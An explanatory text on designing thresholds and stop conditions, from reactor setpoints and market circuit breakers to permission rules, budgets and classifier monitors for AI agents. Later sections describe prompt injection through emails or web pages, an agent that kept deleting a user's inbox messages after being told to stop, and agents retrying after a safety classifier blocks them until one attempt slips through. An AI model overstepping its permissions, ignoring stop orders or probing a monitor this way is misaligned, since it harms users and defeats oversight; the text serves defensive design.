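A later draft, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), explains why the margin can never be exact. Every measurement contains an unknown error, so the pressure at which the system trips varies randomly around the setpoint. The current guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard that calls for a bound on each random error that holds with 95 percent probability at a 95 percent confidence level. Even if the vessel's 0.15 bar were such a bound, larger errors would sometimes occur, which is another reason to keep the safety limit well below the pressure at which the vessel fails.

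### Needless trips

Every extra allowance lowers the setpoint and brings it closer to normal operating pressures. The NRC guide describes a long discussion about one such allowance, for sensor drift. A manufacturer might state that a sensor drifts by up to 0.25 percent of its range in six months, but the plant calibrates it only every 24 months. If the drift goes steadily in one direction, the allowance is four times as large, or 1 percent. If the six-month changes are independent, engineers can take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.5 percent.

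For a sensor with a range of 20 bar on the invented vessel, these allowances are 0.2 and 0.1 bar. Suppose also that the highest reading on a normal day follows a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 8.6 bar and a standard deviation of 0.2 bar.

| Trip setpoint | Needless trips per year |
|---|---|
| 9.25 bar, no allowance for drift | 0.2 |
| 9.15 bar, independent drift | 1.1 |
| 9.05 bar, steady drift | 4.5 |
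| 8.9 bar, an extra margin to be safe | 24 |

One of the two ways of adding up drift leads to about one needless shutdown a year, and the other leads to more than four. With the extra margin in the last row, there are two needless shutdowns a month.

Needless trips can make a plant less safe. The IAEA guide to instrumentation lists stress on equipment, lost production and the need for further safety actions as their effects. It also warns that operators may lose confidence in the equipment and then disregard valid signals. Staff tired of shutdowns may also be tempted to disable the trip.

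Shrinking the allowances is usually better than accepting either the risk or the shutdowns. A valve that closed in 1 second instead of 3 would raise the highest safe setpoint by 0.4 bar, enough to allow for steady drift with almost no needless trips. The 1996 NRC draft listed a lower chance of unwarranted reactor shutdowns among the benefits of calculating setpoints more carefully. If the setpoint still lies within the normal range after such improvements, the plant has to run at a lower pressure.

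### Who decides what a mistake costs

A real bank would have to replace the invented figure of 200 false stops per miss with its own. It could not get this figure from prediction, because choosing it is a value judgement. The choice is most contentious when false stops and misses harm different groups.

After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, where Meta's software suppresses comments that it rates as sufficiently likely to be hostile. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Meta lowered the confidence required to suppress a comment in the region from 80 to 40 percent. When hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold there to 25 percent. The Intercept (2023) also gives the 80 and 25 percent figures, but it relies on the Journal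 too, so all the figures come from one source.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, each threshold would imply how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A threshold of 80 percent would mean that suppressing a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving up a hostile one. At 40 percent, leaving up a hostile comment would be 1.5 times as bad as suppressing a harmless one, and at 25 percent it would be three times as bad. The relative weight of the two mistakes changes by a factor of 12 between 80 and 25 percent. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) works through a threshold of one quarter as an example of weighting the mistakes so that a classifier flags more. A comment that only just reaches the threshold would be harmless one time in five at 80 percent and three times in four at 25 percent.

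Meta attributed the change to the base rate. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold there to match the results in other regions. The formula partly supports this argument. If the scores did not reflect the surge, a sixfold rise in the odds that a comment was hostile would justify a threshold of 40 percent without any change in the cost ratio, and a twelvefold rise would justify 25 percent. Ynetnews reports that comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, but does not make clear whether this counts all comments or only hostile ones. A rise of that size in hostile comments could justify 40 percent, but not 25 percent.

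Even so, matching results between regions is a different aim from minimising the total harm from mistakes. It equalises how much hostility readers see by exposing Palestinian commenters to more wrongful suppression. One threshold everywhere would treat comments with the same score alike but leave more hostile comments visible in some places. Either policy could be called equal treatment, which Meta had publicly promised. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a post by one of the Journal's reporters that reproduces the story's opening, quotes an employee who thought the company's words and actions "seem completely opposed at the moment". The story adds that Meta's tools have struggled to parse the Palestinian Arabic dialect. A less accurate score produces more wrongful suppression for each hostile comment it catches, which is a reason for more caution in lowering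 the threshold for Palestinian commenters.

Meta also lowered the thresholds at which software removed posts from Israel and Gaza for violence, hate speech, incitement or bullying. The Oversight Board (2024), an independent body whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta, reports that the company tried to soften the effect by withholding the "strikes" that normally follow some automatic removals and can lead to account restrictions. This made a false stop less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold under the formula.

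The Board concluded that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts and more likely to remove harmless ones. One case involved a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, with children among the dead and injured. Software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either step. The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed. But according to its decision, the software rejected the appeal because it had "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. An appeal that relies on the same kind of score is unlikely to catch the original mistake.

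Nobody outside Meta can tell from the published evidence how many harmless posts the change removed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship, from more than 60 countries, and cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. Such a collection cannot give an error rate without the number of correct removals. Meta would need that rate to know whether its thresholds reflected how serious it considered each kind of mistake.

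Meta intended the change to be temporary, but as of December 11, 2023, more than two months after the attack, it had not restored the old thresholds. According to PBS, the company said it would give no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations. Nuclear guidance is stricter. The IAEA recommends that a temporary change to a reactor's operating limits receive at least as much assessment and approval as a permanent one, and that every limit have a written justification. For a fraud or moderation threshold, that justification would record the cost ratio, the base rate, who chose them, and the date or fraud rate at which the old setting returns.

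## Designing stop conditions

Designers who make a system stop at a threshold must also decide what stops, what happens to work in progress, who may restart it, and on what evidence. The best-documented examples come from stock markets, where some halts calmed trading and others made it worse.

### What has to be decided

Sensors sometimes give brief false readings, so designers often make a system wait until a reading has stayed beyond the threshold for some time before it stops. Suppose a pressure vessel's sensor reports once a second and 1 reading in 1,000 is falsely high. A system that stopped on a single high reading would stop needlessly about 86 times a day. If the errors are independent, requiring three high readings in a row would cut this to about once in 32 years.

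The two extra seconds of delay let the pressure rise another 0.4 bar, which lowers the highest safe setpoint from 9.25 bar to 8.85. The vessel's normal daily peaks would exceed the lower setpoint about 39 times a year. A second sensor would filter out most false readings without the delay.

The designers must also choose what happens after a stop. If the invented bank's fraud software fails, the bank can either hold every payment or release every payment unchecked until engineers fix it. About 69,000 payments arrive during a ten-minute outage. At the usual rate of 1 fraud in 10,000, releasing them lets through about 7 frauds, which cost as much as 1,400 false stops. Holding them is cheaper only if a ten-minute delay costs less than a fiftieth of a false stop. During the fraud wave, when 1 payment in 100 is fraudulent, holding them is cheaper as long as the delay costs less than twice as much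 as a false stop. The bank should therefore base the fallback on the current fraud rate. If it holds the payments, the repaired software will have to clear them, because the backlog is more than two days' work for the reviewers.

Restarting needs a different threshold from stopping. A vessel that restarted as soon as the pressure fell below the setpoint could trip again within seconds, so designers usually require a much lower reading first. After a serious stop, someone should also find the cause before the system restarts. Under US rules, a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit may not operate again until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it, which takes the decision away from the company that loses money while the reactor is idle. A restart button with a warning box is much weaker protection, since people learn to click through warnings.

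Exchanges made these choices differently in three cases.

| Choice | E-mini future, May 6, 2010 | Single securities, August 24, 2015 | China's market, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Automatic sell orders would move the price by more than 6 index points | Price stuck at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds | Index of 300 large companies moves 5 percent, then 7 percent, from the previous close |
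| What stops | Trading in one contract | Trading in one security, on all exchanges | Trading in all shares |
| Length | 5 seconds | At least 5 minutes | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day |
| Restart | Automatic | Auction on the security's home exchange, but others could resume after 10 minutes without one | Automatic |

### Five seconds in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies) worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of the two federal market regulators reconstructed that day's crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and MarketWatch published an edited version of their summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

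The company had set its software to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the software sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. The rule relied on volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but volume also rose when the same contracts changed hands repeatedly.

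By 2:45:28 p.m. the contract's price had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and fewer than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then automatically paused trading in the contract. The safeguard is meant to interrupt a chain reaction in which a falling price triggers investors' stop-loss orders, whose sales push the price down and trigger more. The exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds when filling those orders would move the price too far. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but they can't place new market orders, which accept any price.

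Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate subcommittee two weeks later that trading had resumed slightly above its low and the price had risen by more than 40 points, or almost 4 percent, in three minutes (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Duffy had an interest in crediting the five-second pause, but the regulators' staff also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during it. The mutual fund company's software kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller.

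The pause applied to everyone trading the contract at once, and it gave buyers time to place orders before the next sale. Nobody had time to sell ahead of it, because the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. This is only one case, and the price might have recovered anyway. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

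Other stops that afternoon had the opposite effect. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data and assess the risk. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at about 2:45, buyers for individual shares disappeared. Stop-loss orders, which had helped investors in the experiment sell their losing holdings, pushed some share prices down further because few people were buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

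The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Duffy believed that this sent orders to places with fewer buyers. Two of his examples fit, since Procter & Gamble and Accenture reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds after New York slowed them. The third, 3M, doesn't fit, because the times he gave put its low almost five minutes before the slowdown.

### Halts that repeated in August 2015

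US exchanges responded to the 2010 crash with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a price band. If a security's price stays at the edge of the band, trading in it halts on every exchange, so orders can't move to another one. On August 24, 2015, after share prices had fallen heavily in Asia, the system triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like ordinary stock, an average of more than three halts each.

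Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Because the system treats rises and falls alike, it mostly interrupted the recovery.

The Investment Company Institute, a trade body for funds, blamed the restart rules. Its *Traders, Start Your Engines* reports that some halts came within a minute of trading starting or resuming, and that exchanges had different procedures for setting the reopening price and handling waiting orders. On one exchange, NYSE Arca, the reopening auction could set a price only within a fixed range of the last price. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that such ranges left orders unfilled. Unfilled buy orders could push the price straight back to the edge of its band and cause another halt.

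Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, also often stayed out of the auctions. Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, thought this kept the cycle going, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*.

The fund industry had an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules rather than its products. A competing explanation is that traders could not value the funds because many of the shares the funds held had not begun trading in New York. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Nadig points to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 and held no New York-listed shares, yet fell as far below the value of its holdings as a comparable S&P 500 fund.

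The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, did not act on the morning of August 24, 2015, because the published index understated the fall. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that the index used prices from each share's home exchange. Many New York shares opened late, so the index still included their closing prices from the previous Friday. It showed a fall of 5.2 percent, while a fund tracking the same index had fallen 7.8 percent. Nobody knows whether a halt would have helped, but a trigger should not depend on data that goes out of date in the emergency it is meant to detect.

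### Restarting on evidence

The SEC approved a new restart rule in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). After a trading halt, other exchanges must wait until the security's home exchange reports a reopening price and new price bands are in place. Previously, they could resume after ten minutes if the home exchange had not reopened the security. If a technical fault prevents the home exchange from reopening, the others may still resume after at least ten minutes, with bands three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

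Nasdaq's version of the reopening auction (Federal Register, 2016) collects orders for five minutes and reopens the security only if they balance at a price within set limits. Otherwise it waits another five minutes and raises the upper limit under buying pressure or lowers the lower limit under selling pressure.

Suppose a fall halts trading in a fund when the lower edge of its price band is 40 dollars, and buyers and sellers would agree on 35. The first limit on the reopening price is 5 percent below 40, or 38 dollars, so trading stays closed. The limit falls to 36 after ten minutes, which is still too high, and to 34 after fifteen, when the fund reopens at 35. Under the old rule, other exchanges could have resumed trading after ten minutes without a reopening price.

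Under this rule, a halt ends when there is evidence that buyers and sellers have agreed on a price, instead of after a set time. The drawbacks are that the halt has no fixed maximum length and that ending it still depends on buyers showing up. Noll said most investors on the buying side prefer an open market, even one with flawed prices.

### Rushing to sell in January 2016

China's circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, and halted the market twice that day. It did so again on January 7, when trading ended less than half an hour after the opening. On both days, the first halt lasted 15 minutes, and the index reached the 7 percent threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker from January 8.

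Traders may have sold early because they feared being locked in, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that selling immediately costs an investor 0.5 percent through a worse price, while being unable to sell until the next day costs 3 percent. Selling immediately makes sense once the chance of a closure exceeds one in six. Each sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, giving others more reason to sell. A five-second pause that costs an investor 0.02 percent does not create this incentive, even if everyone expects it.

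The regulator's account partly supports this explanation. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had hastened them, because some investors traded early as the index approached a threshold. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a theoretical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile and becomes more likely to trigger as the price approaches its threshold. The model shows that the effect can arise among rational traders, but it does not measure how much of China's fall the effect caused.

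The breaker may not have caused most of the decline. Worries about the economy and the currency were already pushing prices down, and traders who sold after a pause might have been acting on those worries. The same index fell about 6 percent on January 26, when no breaker was in force. Two days of halts are too few to separate these causes.

The United States has more experience with market-wide halts. Its first two thresholds are falls of 7 and 13 percent, according to an exchange filing with the SEC. Trading halted four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the second threshold. This suggests that a market-wide halt does not always start a rush to the next threshold. But it is weak evidence against the magnet effect in China, where the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day. The US market closes for the day only after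 a fall of 20 percent, so sellers had less reason to fear being locked in.

### What halting can guarantee

Halting trading can stop a share from selling for a cent, but it cannot ensure that anyone will buy the share. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved a general form of this limit for a monitor that watches a program's steps and can halt it before a forbidden one, but cannot predict what the program will do later or change its actions.

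A monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only policies with three features. Whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it. And any violation must occur by some definite point in the run. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. An example is "never send a message after reading the secret file", which a monitor can enforce by halting the program just before it sends one.

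A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" by stopping the program. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still arrive, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation, and halting the program would ensure that no answer came. With a ten-second deadline, the monitor can detect a violation but still cannot prevent one, because stopping the program doesn't produce an answer or keep time from passing.

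A policy that has all three features may still be impossible to enforce. The monitor has to detect the relevant steps and be able to prevent them. A pressure sensor can detect a dangerous rise in pressure but fail to prevent it if the valve takes too long to close.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying, such as a simpler control mode or a route to the nearest suitable airport, and must ensure the fallback remains available. This is why aviation rules limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport it could reach on one engine.

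The stop condition has to trigger early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a drone flies away from its base at 15 metres a second with the wind behind it and can return at only 9. Its battery lasts 24 minutes, of which it needs 4 for landing. It must turn back after 7.5 minutes, since the return takes 12.5. A rule to turn back at half battery would let it fly out for 12 minutes, and it would run out of power more than 4 kilometres from base.

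Handing control to a person is a safe fallback only if the person has time to understand the situation. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover.

Some systems on the ground have the same problem. A trading firm that stops its software still owns whatever it has bought. In 2010, firms also worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades but not the offsetting ones, leaving them exposed to further price changes. A firm designing a stop therefore has to decide whether to keep, sell or hedge what it holds.

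### Kill switches and budgets for AI agents

Stop conditions are harder to specify for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can anticipate and describe those events. An agent working in unfamiliar situations will often do something nobody listed. The paper adds that rolling back an agent's work may also be impossible.

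Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisations that use the systems. Those organisations must monitor the systems and suspend them when certain risks arise, but the paper concludes that the Act does not clearly require them to put the specified measures into practice. A provider could therefore specify a good stop condition that the organisation using the system never installs.

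The objection to kill switches is strong when the trigger is a description of bad behaviour, but weaker when it is a budget, meaning a limit on the time, money or number of actions an agent may use before it stops. A budget of 200 actions works the same way whether the agent is stuck in a loop, following a fraudster's instructions or making a mistake nobody has seen before. It also meets the requirements of Schneider's result, because the 201st action is a definite violation that a monitor can prevent. Even if nobody had foreseen the fault, a limit on losses could have contained the damage at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost over 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes in 2012.

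Suppose the invented bank lets an agent pay refunds of up to 500 dollars each, with a limit of 20,000 dollars a day. Honest refunds average 12,000 dollars a day, with a standard deviation of 2,500. If daily totals follow a bell curve, honest refunds alone will exceed the limit about once in four years. A fraudster who tricks the agent can take at most 20,000 dollars a day, however the trick works.

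The bank has to enforce this limit in its payment system, where the agent cannot change it, and count each refund before the money leaves. Otherwise, ten copies of the agent could check the total at the same moment, find that they had spent 19,500 dollars, and each pay another 500, bringing the total to 24,500. The bank also needs a smaller limit for each customer, so that one fraudster cannot use up the day's refunds.

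Budgets still require some foresight, because designers must know which quantity grows with the harm. An agent that emails the bank's customer database to a stranger uses one action and almost no money. No useful budget on actions or spending would prevent that, so the bank has to block the action itself or require approval for it.

A budget also does not ensure that the agent stops in a safe state. If an agent moving 1,000 customer accounts to a new system runs out of actions after 600, some customers may have their money in one system and their standing orders in the other. The bank could have the agent move one account at a time and finish or reverse each move before starting the next. It could also set aside part of the budget for finishing or reversing the last move, as the drone keeps enough battery to land.

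## Writing permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file, sending an email or paying a refund. Ordinary software carries out each call, so people can decide beforehand which calls it will accept. Most products let them write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call run, a never rule (often labelled "deny") blocks it, and an ask rule holds it until a person decides. People write many ask rules, which leave the decision until the agent makes the call.

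### One tool call, step by step

The invented bank already lets an agent pay refunds within a daily limit. Suppose it adds three rules:

- allow refunds of up to 500 dollars;
- ask a member of staff before refunding a payment more than 90 days old;
- never send a refund to an account other than the one that paid.

If a customer asks an AI agent for a 180-dollar refund, the agent cannot move the money itself. It can only produce a request that names the refund tool, the payment, the account and the amount. A permission program labels the request with the facts that the rules depend on, such as the age of the payment. It should take these facts from the bank's records, because an agent fooled by a fraudster may describe the refund wrongly. The program then finds every rule that matches, applies the strictest, and carries out the request, refuses it or refers it to a member of staff. The agent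 receives the outcome and may try something else.

| Request | Rules that match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 180 dollars from last week's payment, to the account that paid | Allow | Runs |
| 180 dollars from last year's payment, to the account that paid | Allow, ask | Staff decide |
| 180 dollars from last year's payment, to a different account | Allow, ask, never | Refused |
| Email a statement to an outside address | None | Depends on the default |

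The case where no rule matches is easy to forget, and systems handle it differently. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission program that asks a person. In Docker's agent, according to the company's *Permissions* documentation, the outcome depends on a "safety mode" that applies to the whole session.

Products also combine rules differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks "never" rules, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches, according to Anthropic's documentation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also applies the strictest matching rule. Docker's agent checks "allow" rules before "ask" rules, so it would run the bank's second refund without anyone seeing it.

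When the strictest matching rule wins, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad never rule. In Anthropic's example, a rule against every command that begins with "aws" (the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud) also blocks the commands that a narrower rule allows. A bank that wants its agent to email nobody outside the bank except its auditor has to write the exception into the never rule, or block outside email by default and allow the auditor. Codex supports the second approach, and OpenAI says narrow rules are often a better fit than giving the agent broader access.

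An organisation can also add its own check, called a hook, which runs before Claude Code looks at the rules. A hook can block a call, but the never and ask rules still apply to any call it approves, according to Anthropic. A faulty hook can therefore block calls needlessly, but it cannot cancel a never rule.

### Why the rules sit outside the model

The bank could instead put the same three sentences in the agent's prompt. The language model would process them along with the customer's emails and everything else in its context. Its requests would usually comply, but nothing would block a request that didn't. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

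Attackers can also undermine the prompt through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A permission program that ignores such text still blocks the forbidden refund, however many times the agent requests it.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes enforcing an application's limits this way, so that they do not depend on any agent restraining itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that, more broadly, many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from changing the software around the model rather than the model itself.

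A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code applies permission rules inside its own program, while the operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits the files and connections that commands can reach. A rule against reading a password file stops the agent's built-in reading tool, but a script that the agent runs might still open the file. The sandbox stops the script but does not govern the built-in tool, so protecting the file requires both the rule and the sandbox.

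Codex likewise has separate controls for what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default network access is off, a sandbox typically confines the agent to its current workspace, and a separate policy determines when it stops for approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin advise setting both controls deliberately, once, instead of clicking through prompts. The bank also needs both, because a sandbox can't separate deserved refunds from fraudulent ones.

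### Labelling tools by what they do

A rule about spending money works only if the program can identify which tools spend money. Yan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, label tools by consequence, such as spending, deleting or sending, based on each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan then compared its labels with those of three people on 120 tools, including deliberately ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

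On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched people's full set of action labels for 69 percent and their main action for 90 percent. Across all 120 tools, the model got 73 percent of full sets right, compared with 43 percent for keyword matching.

Yan next simulated a never rule for each kind of action. With the model's labels, the rules let through 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut the share wrongly let through to 11 percent but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7 percent. This helped little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and the model was confident in many of its wrong labels. Over ten runs, the model also gave varying action labels to five of ten difficult tools, while its labels for ten clear tools never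 changed.

Ordinary tools would probably produce fewer errors than this set. But Yan did not test tools with misleading descriptions, which a hostile supplier would write. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Each label also covers a whole tool, so a general database tool gets the same label whether the agent reads one row or deletes a table. A bank whose agent has twenty tools should have staff label them by hand and also write rules about the tools' inputs.

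Yan surveys several research systems that produce rules in those narrower terms. Progent generates rules about tools and their inputs, and MiniScope reconstructs a hierarchy of permissions from those that service providers already define. Conleash reuses a person's approval only for calls within set bounds. Janus turns one approval into a broader rule, but tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

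### What people do with the rules

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules beforehand. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

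One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions. The third group first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

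| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, after adjustment for the order and type of action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

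The 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The ask rules sent 199 overreach requests back to them for approval, and they approved 133. The allow rules let through only 15 more. If the rule-writers had approved requests as rarely as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

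The rule-writers' higher approval rate does not come from the cautious ones choosing "never" and so receiving no prompts. If every action that a "never" rule blocked is counted as a refusal, they still approved 133 of 230 actions, or 58 percent. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, but writing a rule may have given the rule-writers the impression that the system had already screened whatever reached them. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did.

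Choosing "ask" was partly sensible, because the categories were broad. Outside private information, participants wrote six never rules, which blocked 11 overreach actions and also 11 actions that were needed that day. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a never rule there would not have blocked anything needed. Participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category. If all 35 had chosen "never" for it, they would have blocked 54 percent of the overreach, close to the other groups.

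Before the task, participants had also said how they wanted the assistant to handle examples of such actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example was later asked to approve a matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds. A "never" rule would have held them to their first answer, as the automatic sales held investors to the selling price they had named.

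People who wrote rules spent about 98 seconds each on prompts, against 142 for those who approved everything, but they also spent about 31 seconds writing the rules. The difference in total time was not statistically reliable over one day. If the rules lasted a month, they would save about 45 seconds a day, which adds up to far more time than it took to write them.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its participants supervised one scripted day with nothing of their own at stake. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan put everyone who joined late in the rule-writing group. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved everything was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment also compared whole designs, so it cannot show whether narrower categories would have led people to commit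 themselves more often.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would approve 99 percent of the prompts if 99 percent were harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests they review whole plans more carefully than single commands.

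An experiment in the same article is better evidence, because the right answer was known. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than they would with their own code, and Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it was arguing for.

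Yan's participants refused far more, almost 60 percent of overreach when they saw every action. At least two differences between the settings could explain this. Yan described each action in plain words, whereas the testers had to read a command. Also, 7 of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while the testers, like real approvers, saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's figures may therefore overstate how well human approval works in practice.

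Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with use. Approvers have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need to judge them. This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from older automation and chatbots. It recommends deliberate pauses at important points, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating approvers.

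Tired users also write bad rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. A tool that suggests rules based on past approvals would have the same problem, because a user who approves 97 percent of prompts would lead it to suggest allowing nearly everything.

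### Handing the question to a model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model answers most permission prompts in place of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Users' narrow allow rules still apply, but the software sets aside broad ones because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second model, a classifier, checks every other action against more than twenty written block rules and the user's request.

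The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of earlier calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| Anthropic's test | First pass only | Both passes |
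|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the needless blocks, but it misses nearly three times as many of the real cases. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. At the bank, this would mean treating a customer's request to "sort out my account" as permission to close it.

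In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of those it missed. If the bank had sent every command to both, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, so human approval would have added almost nothing. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

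When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user is asked to decide, or the program ends if there is no user. If the classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous attempts, an agent that kept trying would have a 43 percent chance of getting through before the third block. Users who cannot accept that risk need a never rule. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier should never approve even when the user asks.

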